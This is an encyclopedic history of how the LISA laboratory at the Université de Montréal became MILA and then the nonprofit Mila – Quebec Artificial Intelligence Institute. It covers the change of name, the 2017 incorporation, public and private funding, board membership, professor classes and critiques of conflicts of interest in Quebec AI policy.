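# How the LISA laboratory became Mila, the Quebec AI Institute

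## The LISA laboratory and its change of name to MILA

Mila – Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute is a research institute in Montreal that works mainly on machine learning. It began in 1993 as a laboratory at the Université de Montréal (UdeM), the city's large French-language university, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. The laboratory was first called the Laboratoire d'informatique des systèmes adaptatifs (LISA), or roughly "computing laboratory for adaptive systems". Between about 2015 and 2019 it changed its name, became a nonprofit corporation separate from the university and moved off campus. The name changed first, and Bengio's group was using the new one by February 2015, more than two years before the corporation existed.

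### LISA and its neighbours

LISA became known for deep learning, a form of machine learning, in which a computer learns a task from examples. Deep learning combines many simple mathematical operations, loosely inspired by neurons, into a network. Training adjusts these operations so that the network represents its input at several levels of abstraction.

Bengio gave much the same explanation in a conversation that Microsoft published in 2017. He added that researchers took up the idea in the late 1950s and dropped it, returned to it in the early 1980s, and had lost interest again by about the early 1990s. LISA was therefore founded when interest was low. The breakthroughs in speech and object recognition that revived the field came around 2012, when the laboratory was nearly twenty years old.

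McGill University, the English-language university across town, also had a machine learning group, the Reasoning and Learning Lab, which dates from 2001. In an early description, McGill said the lab studied probabilistic systems and listed decision making under uncertainty and reinforcement learning among its main interests. In reinforcement learning, a computer acts without being shown the right answer and finds out only after a long series of actions whether they were good or bad. Much of the lab's early work was in robotics, including navigation in public spaces and the detection of people by sensors. Doina Precup, Joelle Pineau and Prakash Panangaden co-directed the lab. By about 2017, Jackie Cheung, a specialist in natural language processing, had joined them, and the lab had 60 graduate students, according to McGill's *Chercheurs de renommée mondiale et recherche de pointe en intelligence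 artificielle*.

The two groups had good reason to work together, since deep learning and reinforcement learning combine well. In the Microsoft conversation, Bengio called their combination probably the best-known case of deep learning joining an older approach. The groups did not merge, though. A later page, McGill University's *Reasoning and Learning Lab*, describes the McGill group as "a core member" of Mila that still has its own name, eight co-directors and rooms on the McGill campus.

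Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school, and HEC Montréal, a business school, were also involved. Both are affiliated with UdeM, while McGill is not. Writers of the period could therefore count two universities, UdeM and McGill, or four institutions if they included the affiliated schools.

It also helps distinguish Mila from IVADO, the Institute for Data Valorization, which UdeM, Polytechnique and HEC founded without McGill. On 6 September 2016 IVADO won C$93.6 million from the federal Canada First Research Excellence Fund. HEC Montréal's *IVADO receives a $93.6 M grant from Canada First* (2016) reports that the grant brought IVADO's overall budget to C$234.1 million. The Government of Canada (2016) described the plan as a strategy for artificial intelligence and big data, and Polytechnique Montréal listed operations research and optimization alongside deep learning among the fields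 IVADO would build on. IVADO thus covered more subjects than Bengio's laboratory, though its membership was narrower. McGill joined later. When IVADO (2023) announced a further federal grant of C$124.5 million, it listed McGill and Université Laval as partners of the three founding schools.

IVADO and the laboratory had many people in common. Bengio was for a time scientific director of both, according to IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio*. In 2016 his laboratory described itself as "core to" the IVADO hub. But the C$93.6 million was IVADO's money and should not be counted as funding the laboratory received.

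### When LISA became MILA

The new name was in use by February 2015, so accounts that date the change to 2016 or 2017 put it too late. *Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning* (Bengio, Lee and colleagues, 2015) is a paper on whether the brain could learn as deep networks do. Its first version, posted on 14 February, gives the affiliation of all four authors as the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, University of Montreal. No earlier use of the name has come to light.

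Seven weeks earlier, on 23 December 2014, *Difference Target Propagation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) gave "Université de Montréal" as its only affiliation. Dong-Hyun Lee and Bengio signed both this paper and the February one. The laboratory may have changed its name that winter, but the December paper is weak evidence for this because the group did not always name its laboratory on its papers. *Pylearn2* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2013), which describes one of the group's software libraries, gave only the university's department of computer science and operations research, although LISA was by then twenty years old. February 2015 is therefore the latest possible date for the new name, which could have been chosen some months earlier.

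The acronym was in use by the start of June, when *Blocks and Fuel* (van Merriënboer, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2015) presented two new tools for training neural networks and attributed them to "the Montreal Institute of Learning Algorithms (MILA)". The affiliations in the same paper have "Institute for", so the wording may not have been quite settled. The paper also credited MILA with two earlier libraries, GroundHog and the Pylearn2 of the 2013 paper. Since the laboratory's members were already attributing LISA's work to MILA, this is good evidence that MILA was LISA renamed and not a separate new body. They kept some of their code in online repositories labelled "mila-udem", which combines the names of the laboratory and its university.

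A month later, on 6 July 2015, the Centre de recherches mathématiques (CRM) announced in its notice *MILA* that MILA was now one of its laboratories (Centre de recherches mathématiques, 2015). The CRM is a Montreal institute that gathers Quebec researchers from across the mathematical sciences, and Bengio had belonged to its statistics laboratory for years. The notice names Bengio as MILA's head and also gives the laboratory's French name, Institut des algorithmes d'apprentissage de Montréal. MILA and the CRM were organising a summer school on deep learning and expected close to two hundred participants. The CRM also hoped that the new laboratory would give it a larger part in the Quebec government's digital strategy.

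In the CRM's notice, the "incorporation of MILA into the CRM" meant an affiliation between research groups, not Mila's later incorporation as a legal entity. MILA stayed inside the university.

The old name lingered among the laboratory's own members, which may be one source of the later datings. In a batch of profiles that Mila (2016) posted on 30 March 2016, the doctoral student Çaglar Gulçehre gave "Lisa Lab" as the place of study, and Asja Fischer, a former postdoctoral researcher, wrote "Montreal Institute for Machine Learning", which was never the name at all. (The date is that of posting, and Gulçehre could have written the text earlier.)

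No stated reason for the laboratory's change of name has come to light. Mila's later summary of its own history lists LISA first and MILA second, but gives no date or motive for the change. The CRM did not mention LISA. The new name is in English, includes the city, and replaces "laboratory" with "institute". All of this would suit a group that wanted to be known abroad, but that motive is a guess from the wording.

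### A laboratory with members at several universities

In 2015 and 2016, MILA was a university research group with a single head, although it was called an institute. It was unusual because people had begun to apply its name to professors whom UdeM did not employ. Two grants show how this worked.

The first came from Google, which in November 2016 renewed a Focused Research Award that Bengio already held and gave new ones to seven others: Pascal Vincent, Aaron Courville, Christopher Pal, Simon Lacoste-Julien, Laurent Charlin, Doina Precup and Joelle Pineau. The eight awards totalled US$3.375 million, or about C$4.5 million, over three years. Google called this a donation to MILA and all the recipients MILA faculty, although Precup and Pineau were professors at McGill and directed a laboratory there.

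The company described the donation as bridging UdeM and McGill, while Mila, then still MILA, described it on its own website as bridging all four institutions. The descriptions differ because they count the institutions differently, and the longer list is more exact. For example, a list of former lab members at McGill University shows that Charlin was a postdoctoral researcher there in 2015 and 2016 and then joined the faculty of HEC.

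In their announcements, Google and the laboratory also gave a figure of more than 150 deep learning researchers, including students, and called this the greatest academic concentration in the world. Google's total was for UdeM and McGill together, and the laboratory's was for "Montreal's top universities", so the figure does not represent the size of MILA.

The second grant came from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation that wanted more technical research on the risks of advanced AI and more people who understood both those risks and machine learning. *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) describes a grant of US$2.4 million over four years, with $1.6 million for Bengio and co-investigators at UdeM and $800,000 for Pineau and Precup at McGill.

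Bengio told Open Philanthropy that the group could productively spend another $400,000 a year on safety research, and Pineau and Precup gave a figure of $200,000 for their own work. Open Philanthropy granted both amounts in full. It thought MILA was already fairly well funded, and some of its technical advisers had reservations about Bengio's research plan. It still let Bengio choose the projects, because AI safety research was a new field and it wanted to keep the options open. It made the grant partly because many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in Bengio's laboratory before moving to other universities or to industry. It would decide in 2020 whether to renew the grant.

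Open Philanthropy dates the award to July 2017. *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, an entry for the same grant from its partner foundation Good Ventures, gives May 2017. Neither organisation explains the difference, though a two-month delay between the decision and its publication would account for it. July is the safer date to cite because Open Philanthropy recommended the grant.

Mila incorporated as a nonprofit that same month, July 2017, but the grant's description does not reflect this. Open Philanthropy called MILA "a machine learning research group based at the Université de Montréal", in a text that MILA's staff reviewed before publication. The description named seven professors as leading the group, Bengio first, and five associate members. Google had called all eight of its recipients MILA faculty without distinction. By the following summer, the six from outside McGill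 were listed as leaders, along with a newcomer, Jian Tang, while the two from McGill, Pineau and Precup, were listed as associates.

Associate members did not need a full-time university post. Hugo Larochelle, who had earned a doctorate in Bengio's laboratory, was also on the list, although Google had hired him to lead its new research group in Montreal. Facebook soon chose Pineau to run its own Montreal laboratory, and the announcement Mila carried described the new director as a McGill professor and "a member of MILA". It also described MILA, led by Bengio, as the world's largest academic research group working on deep learning.

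### From acronym to word

In December 2018, the institute issued "new" rules (the quotation marks are its own) for the use of its name. They allowed three forms: Mila, with only the first letter capitalized in both English and French; Mila – Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute; and Mila – Institut québécois d'intelligence artificielle. According to the rules, the institute had incorporated in 2017 under the longer English name, which its old acronym did not fit. The rules brought everyday usage into line with that legal name, by then about a year and a half old.

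Besides dropping the capitals, the new name replaced "Montreal" with "Quebec" and "learning algorithms" with "artificial intelligence." Mila was no longer an acronym, so the institute could ask people to treat it as a word. Its stated reason was that Mila had become a well-known brand in the world of AI.

In its summary of its history in the same rules, the institute writes that the laboratory was "briefly" named MILA. But judging by the papers and the incorporation, that period lasted at least 29 months, from February 2015 to July 2017, and the capitals remained in use after that. The institute also dates Mila's founding to 1993, applying its newest name to the whole LISA period, much as the laboratory's programmers had done in 2015 when they credited their older software to MILA.

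Under the most specific rule, people were to write "Mila" without an article, as in "about Mila" and never "about the Mila". If in doubt, they were to replace "Mila" with "Google" or "Facebook" and see how the sentence sounded. The CRM had written "le MILA" in its 2015 French notice, as is normal in French for an institute's initials, and the laboratory itself had written "the MILA" when it announced the Google awards.

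## How Mila became a nonprofit corporation and who paid for it

In early 2017 MILA was a research group inside the Université de Montréal, not a separate legal entity. By the end of July it had become a nonprofit corporation. The change came four months after the federal and Quebec governments each announced at least C$100 million for AI.

### The money announced in March 2017

On 22 March 2017 the federal government presented a budget with C$125 million for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy. It put CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, in charge of the money. The Government of Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) names Toronto–Waterloo, Montreal and Edmonton as the three main centres of expertise. CIFAR came to support one institute in each: Vector in Toronto, Mila in Montreal and Amii in Edmonton.

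Much of the money was for professors. *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec* (Colleret and Gingras, 2020) reports that C$88.5 million of the C$125 million went to research chairs, which are funded posts for recruiting or keeping researchers. The paper is a critical account of AI funding in the province by Maxime Colleret and Yves Gingras, who study the history of science and universities at the Université du Québec à Montréal.

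Quebec's plan was broader. The provincial government's March 2017 budget, *The Québec Economic Plan*, set aside C$100 million for an AI "super-cluster", a concentration of universities, companies and investors working in the same field. The cluster had five aims: to attract talent, keep a critical mass of researchers, help companies turn research into products, support start-ups, and have experts and citizens discuss the issues that AI raises. The government planned to draw on the expertise of IVADO, the data science institute, and did not mention MILA in its description of the cluster.

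Half of the C$100 million was for the fiscal year 2016–17, which had only days left. Nothing was scheduled for the next two years, and the rest was to follow in instalments of C$15 million, C$15 million and C$20 million up to 2021–22.

The first half went to the university. In the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Décret 222-2017* (2017), dated 22 March, the Quebec cabinet approved up to C$50 million for UdeM to develop the cluster. It justified the grant by noting that UdeM, HEC Montréal and Polytechnique Montréal had set up an AI research institute, a description that fits IVADO. Mila could not have received the money because it did not yet exist as a corporation.

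### The steering committee and the new corporation

Quebec had asked UdeM to host a steering committee for the cluster. The premier's office announced the committee's 12 members on 15 May 2017, in *100 millions de dollars pour la création de la grappe québécoise* (CNW Telbec, 2017). They came from business and the universities, and the co-chairs were Pierre Boivin, head of the investment company Claridge, and Guy Breton, UdeM's rector. HEC Montréal's *Quebec Investing to Stimulate Research and Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes their task as drawing up a strategic plan to encourage research, new businesses and the use of AI across Quebec. In its March budget, Quebec had also asked the committee to look for private investors.

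Mila incorporated two months later, in July 2017, and the committee delivered its report in May 2018. In Mila's first annual report, *Rapport annuel 2018*, Boivin wrote that the strategy's first aim was to secure the growth and future of academic AI research, and that Mila had incorporated for this reason. The published strategy came too late to have been the cause. The committee may have settled on this aim in its first weeks, or Boivin may have simplified the story afterwards.

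Accounts of who founded the corporation also differ. Boivin credited UdeM and McGill, with the participation of Polytechnique and HEC. Colleret and Gingras named all four institutions as founders, without ranking them. The Quebec government stated in Décret 302-2019 (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2019) that UdeM and the steering committee created Mila to carry out the AI strategy. This version leaves out McGill and has the same problem with dates as Boivin's. The articles of incorporation would be better evidence than these later summaries.

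The corporation had few people until early 2018, when the four institutions grouped their AI specialists under Mila. This gave it a team of 180, including 9 professors and 140 students, though the researchers did not move into shared premises until January 2019. By July 2018 Mila counted 20 professors and 220 students. Some of this growth may come from changes in who was counted. Mila's annual report, for example, describes the original 140 as students in one passage and as "researchers" in another, where it compares them with a later total that includes professors.

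The steering committee submitted its report on 27 May 2018, and Dominique Anglade, Quebec's economy minister, published the resulting strategy on 21 June. According to Mila (2018), the province would give the institute up to C$80 million over five years, as the committee had proposed. Mila also expected C$44 million from CIFAR, partly for its own activities and partly for research chairs.

Colleret and Gingras object to how Quebec arrived at the C$80 million figure. The committee consisted largely of people who managed the AI organisations that stood to gain from its advice, which they suggest may help explain why it recommended so much money. UdeM's rector co-chaired it, and Boivin later chaired Mila's board. This is a conflict of interest, though it does not show that C$80 million was too much. The overlap was also part of the government's design, since the March 2017 budget had UdeM host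 the committee and work with industry and other universities.

### Dating the incorporation

Mila's first accounts cover a period of 255 days ending on 31 March 2018. Counting both the first and last days, that period began on 20 July 2017.

This date is a calculation that assumes the first accounting period began on the day of incorporation. Mila's certificate of incorporation would confirm or correct it, but no copy or register entry has been found. The month is much more certain, because Mila gave July 2017 both in its announcement of July 2018 and in its annual report a year later.

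Mila has since dated its nonprofit status to 2018, both on a page about its history and in a press release (Mila, 2021). That year is wrong if it refers to the incorporation, because a 255-day period that ended in March 2018 must have begun in 2017.

The most likely explanation is that the corporation began to operate on any scale in 2018. In its first 255 days it spent only C$243,135, including C$218,512 on general administration and nothing on research itself. The researchers came together under Mila in early 2018, and the corporation hired its first president, Valérie Pisano, that June. Mila's history page also dates the collaboration between the universities to 2017. The annual report puts the incorporation in 2017 and the grouping of researchers in 2018, so the history page may have the two events reversed.

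According to the 2019 decree, Mila is a nonprofit legal person under the *Canada Not-for-profit Corporations Act*, a federal statute of 2009. The decree gives its name as "MILA – Institut québécois d'intelligence artificielle", with "MILA" still in capitals, but the institute's naming rules give the longer English form as its legal name. The two could be the French and English versions of a single registered name.

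### What a corporation could do

As a nonprofit corporation, Mila could hold money, sign contracts and owe debts in its own name. A university laboratory normally does these things through its university, which had been awkward for MILA because it had professors at several universities. In January 2017, for example, Microsoft promised $6 million in AI research grants to UdeM and $1 million to McGill. Open Philanthropy also split its grant for AI safety research between the two universities.

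After the incorporation, funders could pay Mila directly. In a record for 2018–19, the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists Mila as the legal recipient of money from the Industrial Research Assistance Program, which supports innovation in small and medium-sized companies. The Quebec government had paid its March 2017 grant to the university, but two years later it approved a grant to Mila itself.

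The accounts also show that Mila had become a tenant. By March 2019 its balance sheet included C$2.2 million in lease incentives, which are benefits a landlord gives a tenant for signing a lease. After Pisano, Mila also hired managers and specialists in applied AI, software, finance and communications, but the professors kept their university posts.

The claim that Mila incorporated to gain these powers is an inference. Boivin gave the future of academic research as the reason, and neither Boivin nor the Quebec government wrote that the laboratory's legal position had been an obstacle.

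### Promises and recorded revenue

Mila's revenue in its first two accounting periods was far smaller than the sums that governments had announced:

| Revenue (C$) | 255 days to 31 March 2018 | Year to 31 March 2019 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Government grants | 236,425 | 5,966,583 |
| Research contracts | – | 264,003 |
| Industry sponsorship | – | 194,465 |
| Consulting fees | – | 1,200 |
| Interest | 6,710 | 48,241 |
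| Deferred contributions for capital assets | – | 594,498 |
| **Total** | **243,135** | **7,068,990** |

The gap exists partly because Quebec promised its money over five years, and partly because a nonprofit that receives money for a particular purpose may count it as revenue only as it spends it on that purpose. Until then, the nonprofit records the money as a "deferred contribution", which is a liability because it still owes the work. It counts money for equipment or building work as revenue even more slowly, over the years it uses the asset. The last line of revenue in the table is money for equipment or building work.

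Mila obtained an estimated C$14.8 million in new money in 2018–19. This is the sum of C$5.97 million in government grants that Mila counted as revenue, a C$5.30 million rise in its deferred contributions for purposes other than capital assets, and about C$3.55 million obtained for capital assets. At the end of March 2019 Mila had C$9.2 million in deferred contributions, more than its total revenue for the year.

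That is close to the figure in Colleret and Gingras, who write that Mila received about C$14.5 million from the two governments that year. The small difference may be due to rounding or contributions from other sources. Their figure is compatible with the C$5.97 million in the accounts, because theirs is roughly what Mila received and the accounts show what it had recorded as revenue as it spent the money.

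By either measure, Mila depended on public money. Research contracts and industry sponsorship brought in about C$0.46 million, or 6.5 per cent of recorded revenue. Colleret and Gingras compare that amount with the C$14.5 million in public funds and put it at barely 3 per cent. They add that some of the research contracts may have come from public bodies, and that companies could claim a tax credit of 14 to 30 per cent on research they commissioned from Mila. But this was the corporation's first full year, and the first companies to rent laboratories from it moved in only after the year ended.

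Colleret and Gingras also call Mila "opaque", though the criticism applies more to IVADO Labs and Scale AI, two other publicly funded AI nonprofits. When Colleret and Gingras wrote, Mila had filed a financial report with Corporations Canada, the federal regulator, and the other two had not. Still, the extract in Mila's annual report puts all government grants on one line, so it does not show how much came from Quebec and how much from the federal government.

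### C$124 million or C$144 million?

Funding promised to Mila by name totals C$124 million, with C$80 million from Quebec and C$44 million from CIFAR. Colleret and Gingras give C$144 million because they count all of Quebec's C$100 million cluster budget as Mila's.

The lower total is better because the cluster budget was also meant for start-ups and business, and the province had approved half of it for UdeM before Mila existed. UdeM may have passed some of this money on to Mila, but the published accounts do not identify the payers. Colleret and Gingras themselves report that the committee recommended C$80 million for Mila. The lower total of C$124 million is still a maximum, because Quebec promised "up to" C$80 million.

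It is also unclear how the C$80 million relates to the C$100 million cluster budget. UdeM's grant used half of that budget. The province could not have paid Mila C$80 million from the remaining C$50 million, so it needed new money or a large transfer from UdeM.

Mila got a further C$32.5 million from Quebec's March 2019 budget, the first presented by the Coalition Avenir Québec government after the October 2018 election. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Budget 2019-2020* includes C$100 million for AI research activities. This is easy to confuse with the C$100 million of 2017, but the government divided it among four organisations, as Henderson reported in *CAQ delivers "pragmatic" inaugural Budget with a focus on artificial intelligence* (2019). Besides Mila, IVADO Labs got C$35 million, Prompt Québec C$17.5 million and Scale AI C$15 million.

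The C$32.5 million was probably an instalment of the C$80 million. Boivin described the new budget as confirming commitments, which suggests that the government was keeping an earlier promise. The decree of 27 March 2019 granted the money for Mila's operations and the development of the AI cluster, a purpose that also fits the C$80 million. But the decree does not mention the C$80 million, and no other known document links the two amounts.

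Colleret and Gingras say instead that the C$32.5 million was part of the C$100 million of 2017. They cite a January 2019 news report in which the new government said it would respect the earlier budget. The report is weak evidence because it appeared two months before the government announced the C$32.5 million. The 2017 budget had also scheduled nothing for 2018–19, the year to which Quebec charged the grant. Elsewhere Colleret and Gingras write that the Liberals' defeat cancelled the AI funding the party had promised in 2018, which would leave the status of the C$80 million itself in doubt. It is therefore safest not to add the C$32.5 million to either total.

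Quebec charged the C$32.5 million grant to the fiscal year that ended on 31 March 2019, four days after the decree. Mila's fiscal year ended on the same date, but its new contributions for the year totaled less than half that amount. Mila must therefore have recorded most of the grant later, after the two sides had signed the funding agreement that the decree required.

### Funding after the first five years

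Quebec's later support was smaller than its 2018 promise had implied. The province had promised up to C$80 million over five years, or C$16 million a year. In *Décret 375-2023* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2023), it approved up to C$21 million for the three fiscal years from 2022–23 to 2024–25, or C$7 million a year.

The federal government also began to fund Mila directly, in addition to its funding through CIFAR. It lists an agreement with Mila under the Pan-Canadian strategy. The agreement began in 2021–22, and in March 2025 the government extended it to 2026–27. In a federal registration of July 2025, published by the Investigative Journalism Foundation, Mila reported C$21.2 million in government funding. CIFAR provided C$7.9 million, Quebec's economy ministry C$7.2 million and the federal innovation department C$5.9 million, with small amounts from the National Research Council and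 the City of Montreal. CIFAR and federal bodies together provided nearly two-thirds of the total.

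## Who governs Mila and who belongs to it

As a corporation, Mila needed a board of directors. An interim board served until May 2018, when 12 volunteer directors took over, with Pierre Boivin as chair. Under the board, a president ran the organisation and Bengio led the research as scientific director. The professors were members of Mila, in various classes.

### The board and the two top posts

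The new leadership took shape in less than three weeks. On 3 May 2018 Mila (2018) named Valérie Pisano president and chief executive, starting on 21 May. The interim board elected the 12 directors on 14 May. On 16 May Mila (2018) published their names and announced Bengio's appointment as scientific director, a title he was already using. Mila issued these announcements at the time, so they are better evidence than its annual report, which puts all these steps in June.

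No list of the interim directors has been found. Boivin was already chair on 3 May, and Colleret and Gingras say the chairmanship began in July 2017, the month of incorporation.

The table lists the directors elected in May 2018 and shows which of them had been members of the Quebec government's steering committee on AI, as CNW Telbec listed it in 2017:

| Director | Post in May 2018 | Steering committee |
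|---|---|---|
| Pierre Boivin (chair) | President, Claridge | Co-chair |
| François Bertrand | Director of research and training, Polytechnique | Member |
| Frédéric Bouchard | Dean of arts and sciences, UdeM | – |
| Benoit Boulet | Associate dean of engineering, McGill | – |
| Eugénie Brouillet | Vice-rector for research, Université Laval | – |
| Magaly Charbonneau | Principal, iNovia Capital | Member |
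| Martha Crago | Vice-principal for research, McGill | Member |
| Marie-Josée Hébert | Vice-rector for research, UdeM | Member |
| Anne-Marie Hubert | Associate director for Quebec, EY Canada | – |
| Alexandre Le Bouthillier | Founder and chief operating officer, Imagia | – |
| Josée Morin | Corporate director | – |
| Michael Sabia | President, Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec | – |

Six directors were university officers and six came from outside the universities. UdeM and McGill had two seats each, and Polytechnique and Université Laval, in Quebec City, had one each. HEC had none, although it was one of the four institutions behind Mila and Laval was not. Not all the outside directors represented private business, since Sabia's Caisse manages public pension money.

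Hubert, from an accounting firm, chaired the audit committee, and Hébert chaired the committee on governance and human resources. The province had no director on the board, but Marie-Josée Blais, an assistant deputy minister in Quebec's economy ministry, attended as an observer. Mila listed no federal observer.

Neither Pisano nor Bengio was a director. Pisano had a master's degree in applied economics from HEC and had been in charge of talent at Cirque du Soleil, which had about 3,500 employees and artists. Stéphane Létourneau, the vice-president for partnerships, was a lawyer who had come from UdeM's research administration. Létourneau's work there included helping to set up IVADO and Mila, according to Mila's *Stéphane Létourneau*.

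Mila also has a Scientific Council, which the scientific director chairs. Laurent Charlin, a professor at HEC, had been a member since 2017, according to HEC Montréal's *Laurent Charlin appointed Mila's interim scientific director* (2025), so the council is older than the board elected in 2018. He sat on the council while HEC had no officer on the board.

### A mission in four parts

When Mila announced Pisano's appointment, Boivin said the institute's mission would go beyond academic work and cover training, research, technology transfer and social dialogue. The steering committee listed the same four parts in its report later that month.

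In its first annual report, Mila renamed technology transfer "collaborative projects" and social dialogue "social influence". Its current website calls them "Adoption and Innovation" and "Governance & Global Reach". The new labels are less specific about what Mila does, but the four subjects are recognisably the same.

In the year to March 2019, Mila spent C$1.03 million, or 15 per cent of its expenses, on industry relations and corporate laboratories. It spent C$56,758, less than 1 per cent, on AI for Humanity, the item in its accounts closest to social dialogue. These figures cover only the corporation's own spending. Mila professors also did unpaid work on social dialogue, such as helping to draft the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for the responsible development of AI.

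### What the missing by-laws would settle

No copy of Mila's by-laws or its agreements with the universities has been found. These documents would show who the corporation's legal members are, meaning the people or bodies who can vote at its general meetings. The universities are the most likely members, but no known document confirms this.

In May 2018, Mila announced that its interim board had elected the directors, although under the *Canada Not-for-profit Corporations Act* a corporation's members normally do this. The interim directors may also have been the legal members, or Mila may have simplified the procedure for the press.

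Universities appear to have employed most of the professors, since Mila listed nearly all of them with university titles. Mila's students were enrolled at the four institutions and supervised by Mila professors.

Mila also did not explain who would own inventions, such as one by a McGill professor and a UdeM student working together on its premises. It wrote in its annual report that more than 40 Canadian companies had benefited from technology transfer, and it counted open science among its values.

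### Core, associate and industry members

In its annual report, Mila counted 41 professors as of March 2019: 15 core academic members, 18 associate members and 8 industry members. The report's list of names also totals 41, but it has 19 associates and 7 industry members. The difference is probably due to Michael Rabbat, whom Mila listed as an associate although he worked for both Facebook and McGill.

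Sorted by the university that Mila gave for each person, the list looks like this:

| University | Core academic | Associate | Industry | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| McGill | 6 | 12 | 4 | 22 |
| UdeM | 6 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| HEC Montréal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Polytechnique | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| University of British Columbia | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| None given | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **15** | **19** | **7** | **41** |

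More than half of the professors were at McGill, although Mila had grown out of a UdeM laboratory. But most of the McGill professors were associate members, and the two universities had the same number of core members.

Mila did not define the membership classes in its report. The industry members worked for Google or Microsoft, and most also held part-time or honorary university posts. But five of the 15 core academic members also had company affiliations. Joelle Pineau and Pascal Vincent were at Facebook, Doina Precup at DeepMind, Christopher Pal at Element AI and Simon Lacoste-Julien at Samsung. The distinction between academic and industry members therefore probably depended on a person's main job. Pineau, Precup and Reihaneh Rabbany were the three women among the core members.

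Mila said recruitment had raised its number of professors from 9 in early 2018 to 41 a year later. This overstates the hiring, since Prakash Panangaden, Pineau and Precup, for example, had co-directed McGill's Reasoning and Learning Lab years before. Mila counted Panangaden as an associate and had moved Pineau and Precup from associate to core membership by March 2019.

The growth of the core is a better measure of hiring. If Mila would later have called all nine original professors core members, that group grew from 9 to 15. This comparison is a guess, because Mila did not name the nine, but it fits fairly well with the records of research chairs, which list five of the 15 core members as new hires.

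Mila also called its corporate partners "members", and wrote in its annual report that 19 businesses had become new members. These were different from the industry members, who were individual researchers, and from the corporation's legal members.

### The CIFAR chairs and the professors with two jobs

CIFAR announced the first 29 of the federal strategy's research chairs on 3 December 2018, with C$30 million in total funding. Fourteen went to Mila researchers. According to Mila, the programme was meant to attract and retain more than 50 leading researchers across Canada. By the time of Mila's annual report, its members held 20 of the 46 chairs, and all 15 core members had one.

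Colleret and Gingras listed these 20 people and found that nine had industry affiliations. They thought it odd for public money to support research at some of the world's richest companies. The nine included two people at Google Brain, two at Facebook and one each at DeepMind, Microsoft and Samsung. Bengio and Pal were linked to Element AI, a Montreal start-up that Bengio had co-founded.

The usual defence is that Canada was losing its researchers. Google bought Geoffrey Hinton's start-up in Toronto in March 2013, and American companies then recruited professors and students, as The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy* recounts. A professor with a joint post could take a company job and still teach in Montreal, and the chair gave that professor another reason to stay.

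Colleret and Gingras reply that the threat of a "brain drain" is often impossible to verify. Their own table allows a partial test, because it shows whether CIFAR gave each chair to hire someone or to keep someone:

| Purpose of chair | Chairs | Held by people with industry affiliations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hiring | 9 | 2 |
| Retention | 11 | 7 |

Seven of the 11 people whom CIFAR wanted to keep already had ties to a company. This partly supports the defence, because it shows that companies wanted them. It also supports the critics, because most of those companies already had laboratories in Montreal, so some of the researchers might have stayed without a chair. No one has published what the researchers would have done otherwise.

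The chairs fund each holder's research programme and the training of students, according to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, so they are not simply subsidies to the companies. Still, academic and company research at Mila were becoming harder to separate. About 30 per cent of the papers by its core members in 2018–19 had co-authors from industry, up from 14 per cent a year earlier.

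### Did the advisers end up running what they had recommended?

Colleret and Gingras extend their criticism of the steering committee to AI policy across Quebec. To show that one small group both advised the government and ran the organizations it funded, they mapped the 88 people who sat on the main advisory committees and boards in September 2019, and linked any two who had served on the same body. Bengio had links to 77 of them. Crago and the businesswoman Hélène Desmarais had the next most, with 43 each, followed by Charbonneau with 41 and Boivin with 37.

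The map is good evidence that these people knew one another and worked together. It is weaker evidence of power, because it does not distinguish a chair from an observer, and a seat on one large committee creates many links. Bengio was an observer on the steering committee but not a director of Mila. Colleret and Gingras also write that organisations led partly by Bengio would control more than C$550 million in public funds. That total includes Scale AI, an organisation where Bengio was one of several directors.

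The narrower charge about Mila is better supported. Five of its 12 directors had been members of the steering committee. Three more, Bouchard, Boulet and Sabia, worked for organisations that had someone else on the committee. Blais, the ministry's observer on Mila's board, had also been an observer on the committee.

The overlap is more serious because the interim board elected the five committee members as directors of Mila 13 days before the committee submitted its report. They were already responsible for the institute when the committee formally asked the government to fund it.

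There is an innocent explanation for Crago, Hébert and Bertrand. They were in charge of research at their universities, so they were natural choices both for a committee on research policy and for the board of an institute that depended on those universities' professors. This does not apply to Boivin and Charbonneau, who came from investment firms. Colleret and Gingras point out that Boivin's firm, Claridge, part-owned a building across from Mila's future premises, and that Microsoft moved its Montreal laboratory there in 2018. Claridge therefore stood to gain if AI companies gathered in the neighbourhood, though this does not show that the prospect influenced Boivin's advice.

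Imagia, a company that applies AI to medicine, raises a different problem because Le Bouthillier, its founder and later chief executive, sat on Mila's board and so helped oversee an institute whose scientific director, Bengio, was an Imagia co-founder. Imagia was also among the first companies to rent space from Mila.

Colleret and Gingras write of an "appearance" of conflicts of interest but do not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and they note that the federal *Conflict of Interest Act* applies only to public office holders. Mila's directors were, however, subject to the not-for-profit statute, which requires directors to disclose a material interest in a contract with their corporation and generally bars them from voting on it. Mila's board minutes would show whether Le Bouthillier followed these rules when Imagia became a tenant, but they are not public.

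The critics also object that the committee favoured a few universities over the rest of Quebec. Mila's board was slightly broader because it included Université Laval, but most of the province's universities had no seat on it.

### After Bengio

Bengio stepped down as scientific director in March 2025 and became Mila's scientific adviser. *Mila picks former Google Brain Montreal head as new scientific director* (Hemmadi, 2025) attributes the change to the launch of LawZero, a nonprofit AI laboratory. Charlin, a professor at HEC, led Mila's research as interim scientific director for about five months.

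Hugo Larochelle became Mila's permanent scientific director on 2 September 2025. The board and the Scientific Council appointed the seven-member committee that ran the selection (Mila, 2025). The researchers therefore had a formal part in choosing their new head, at least through the council.

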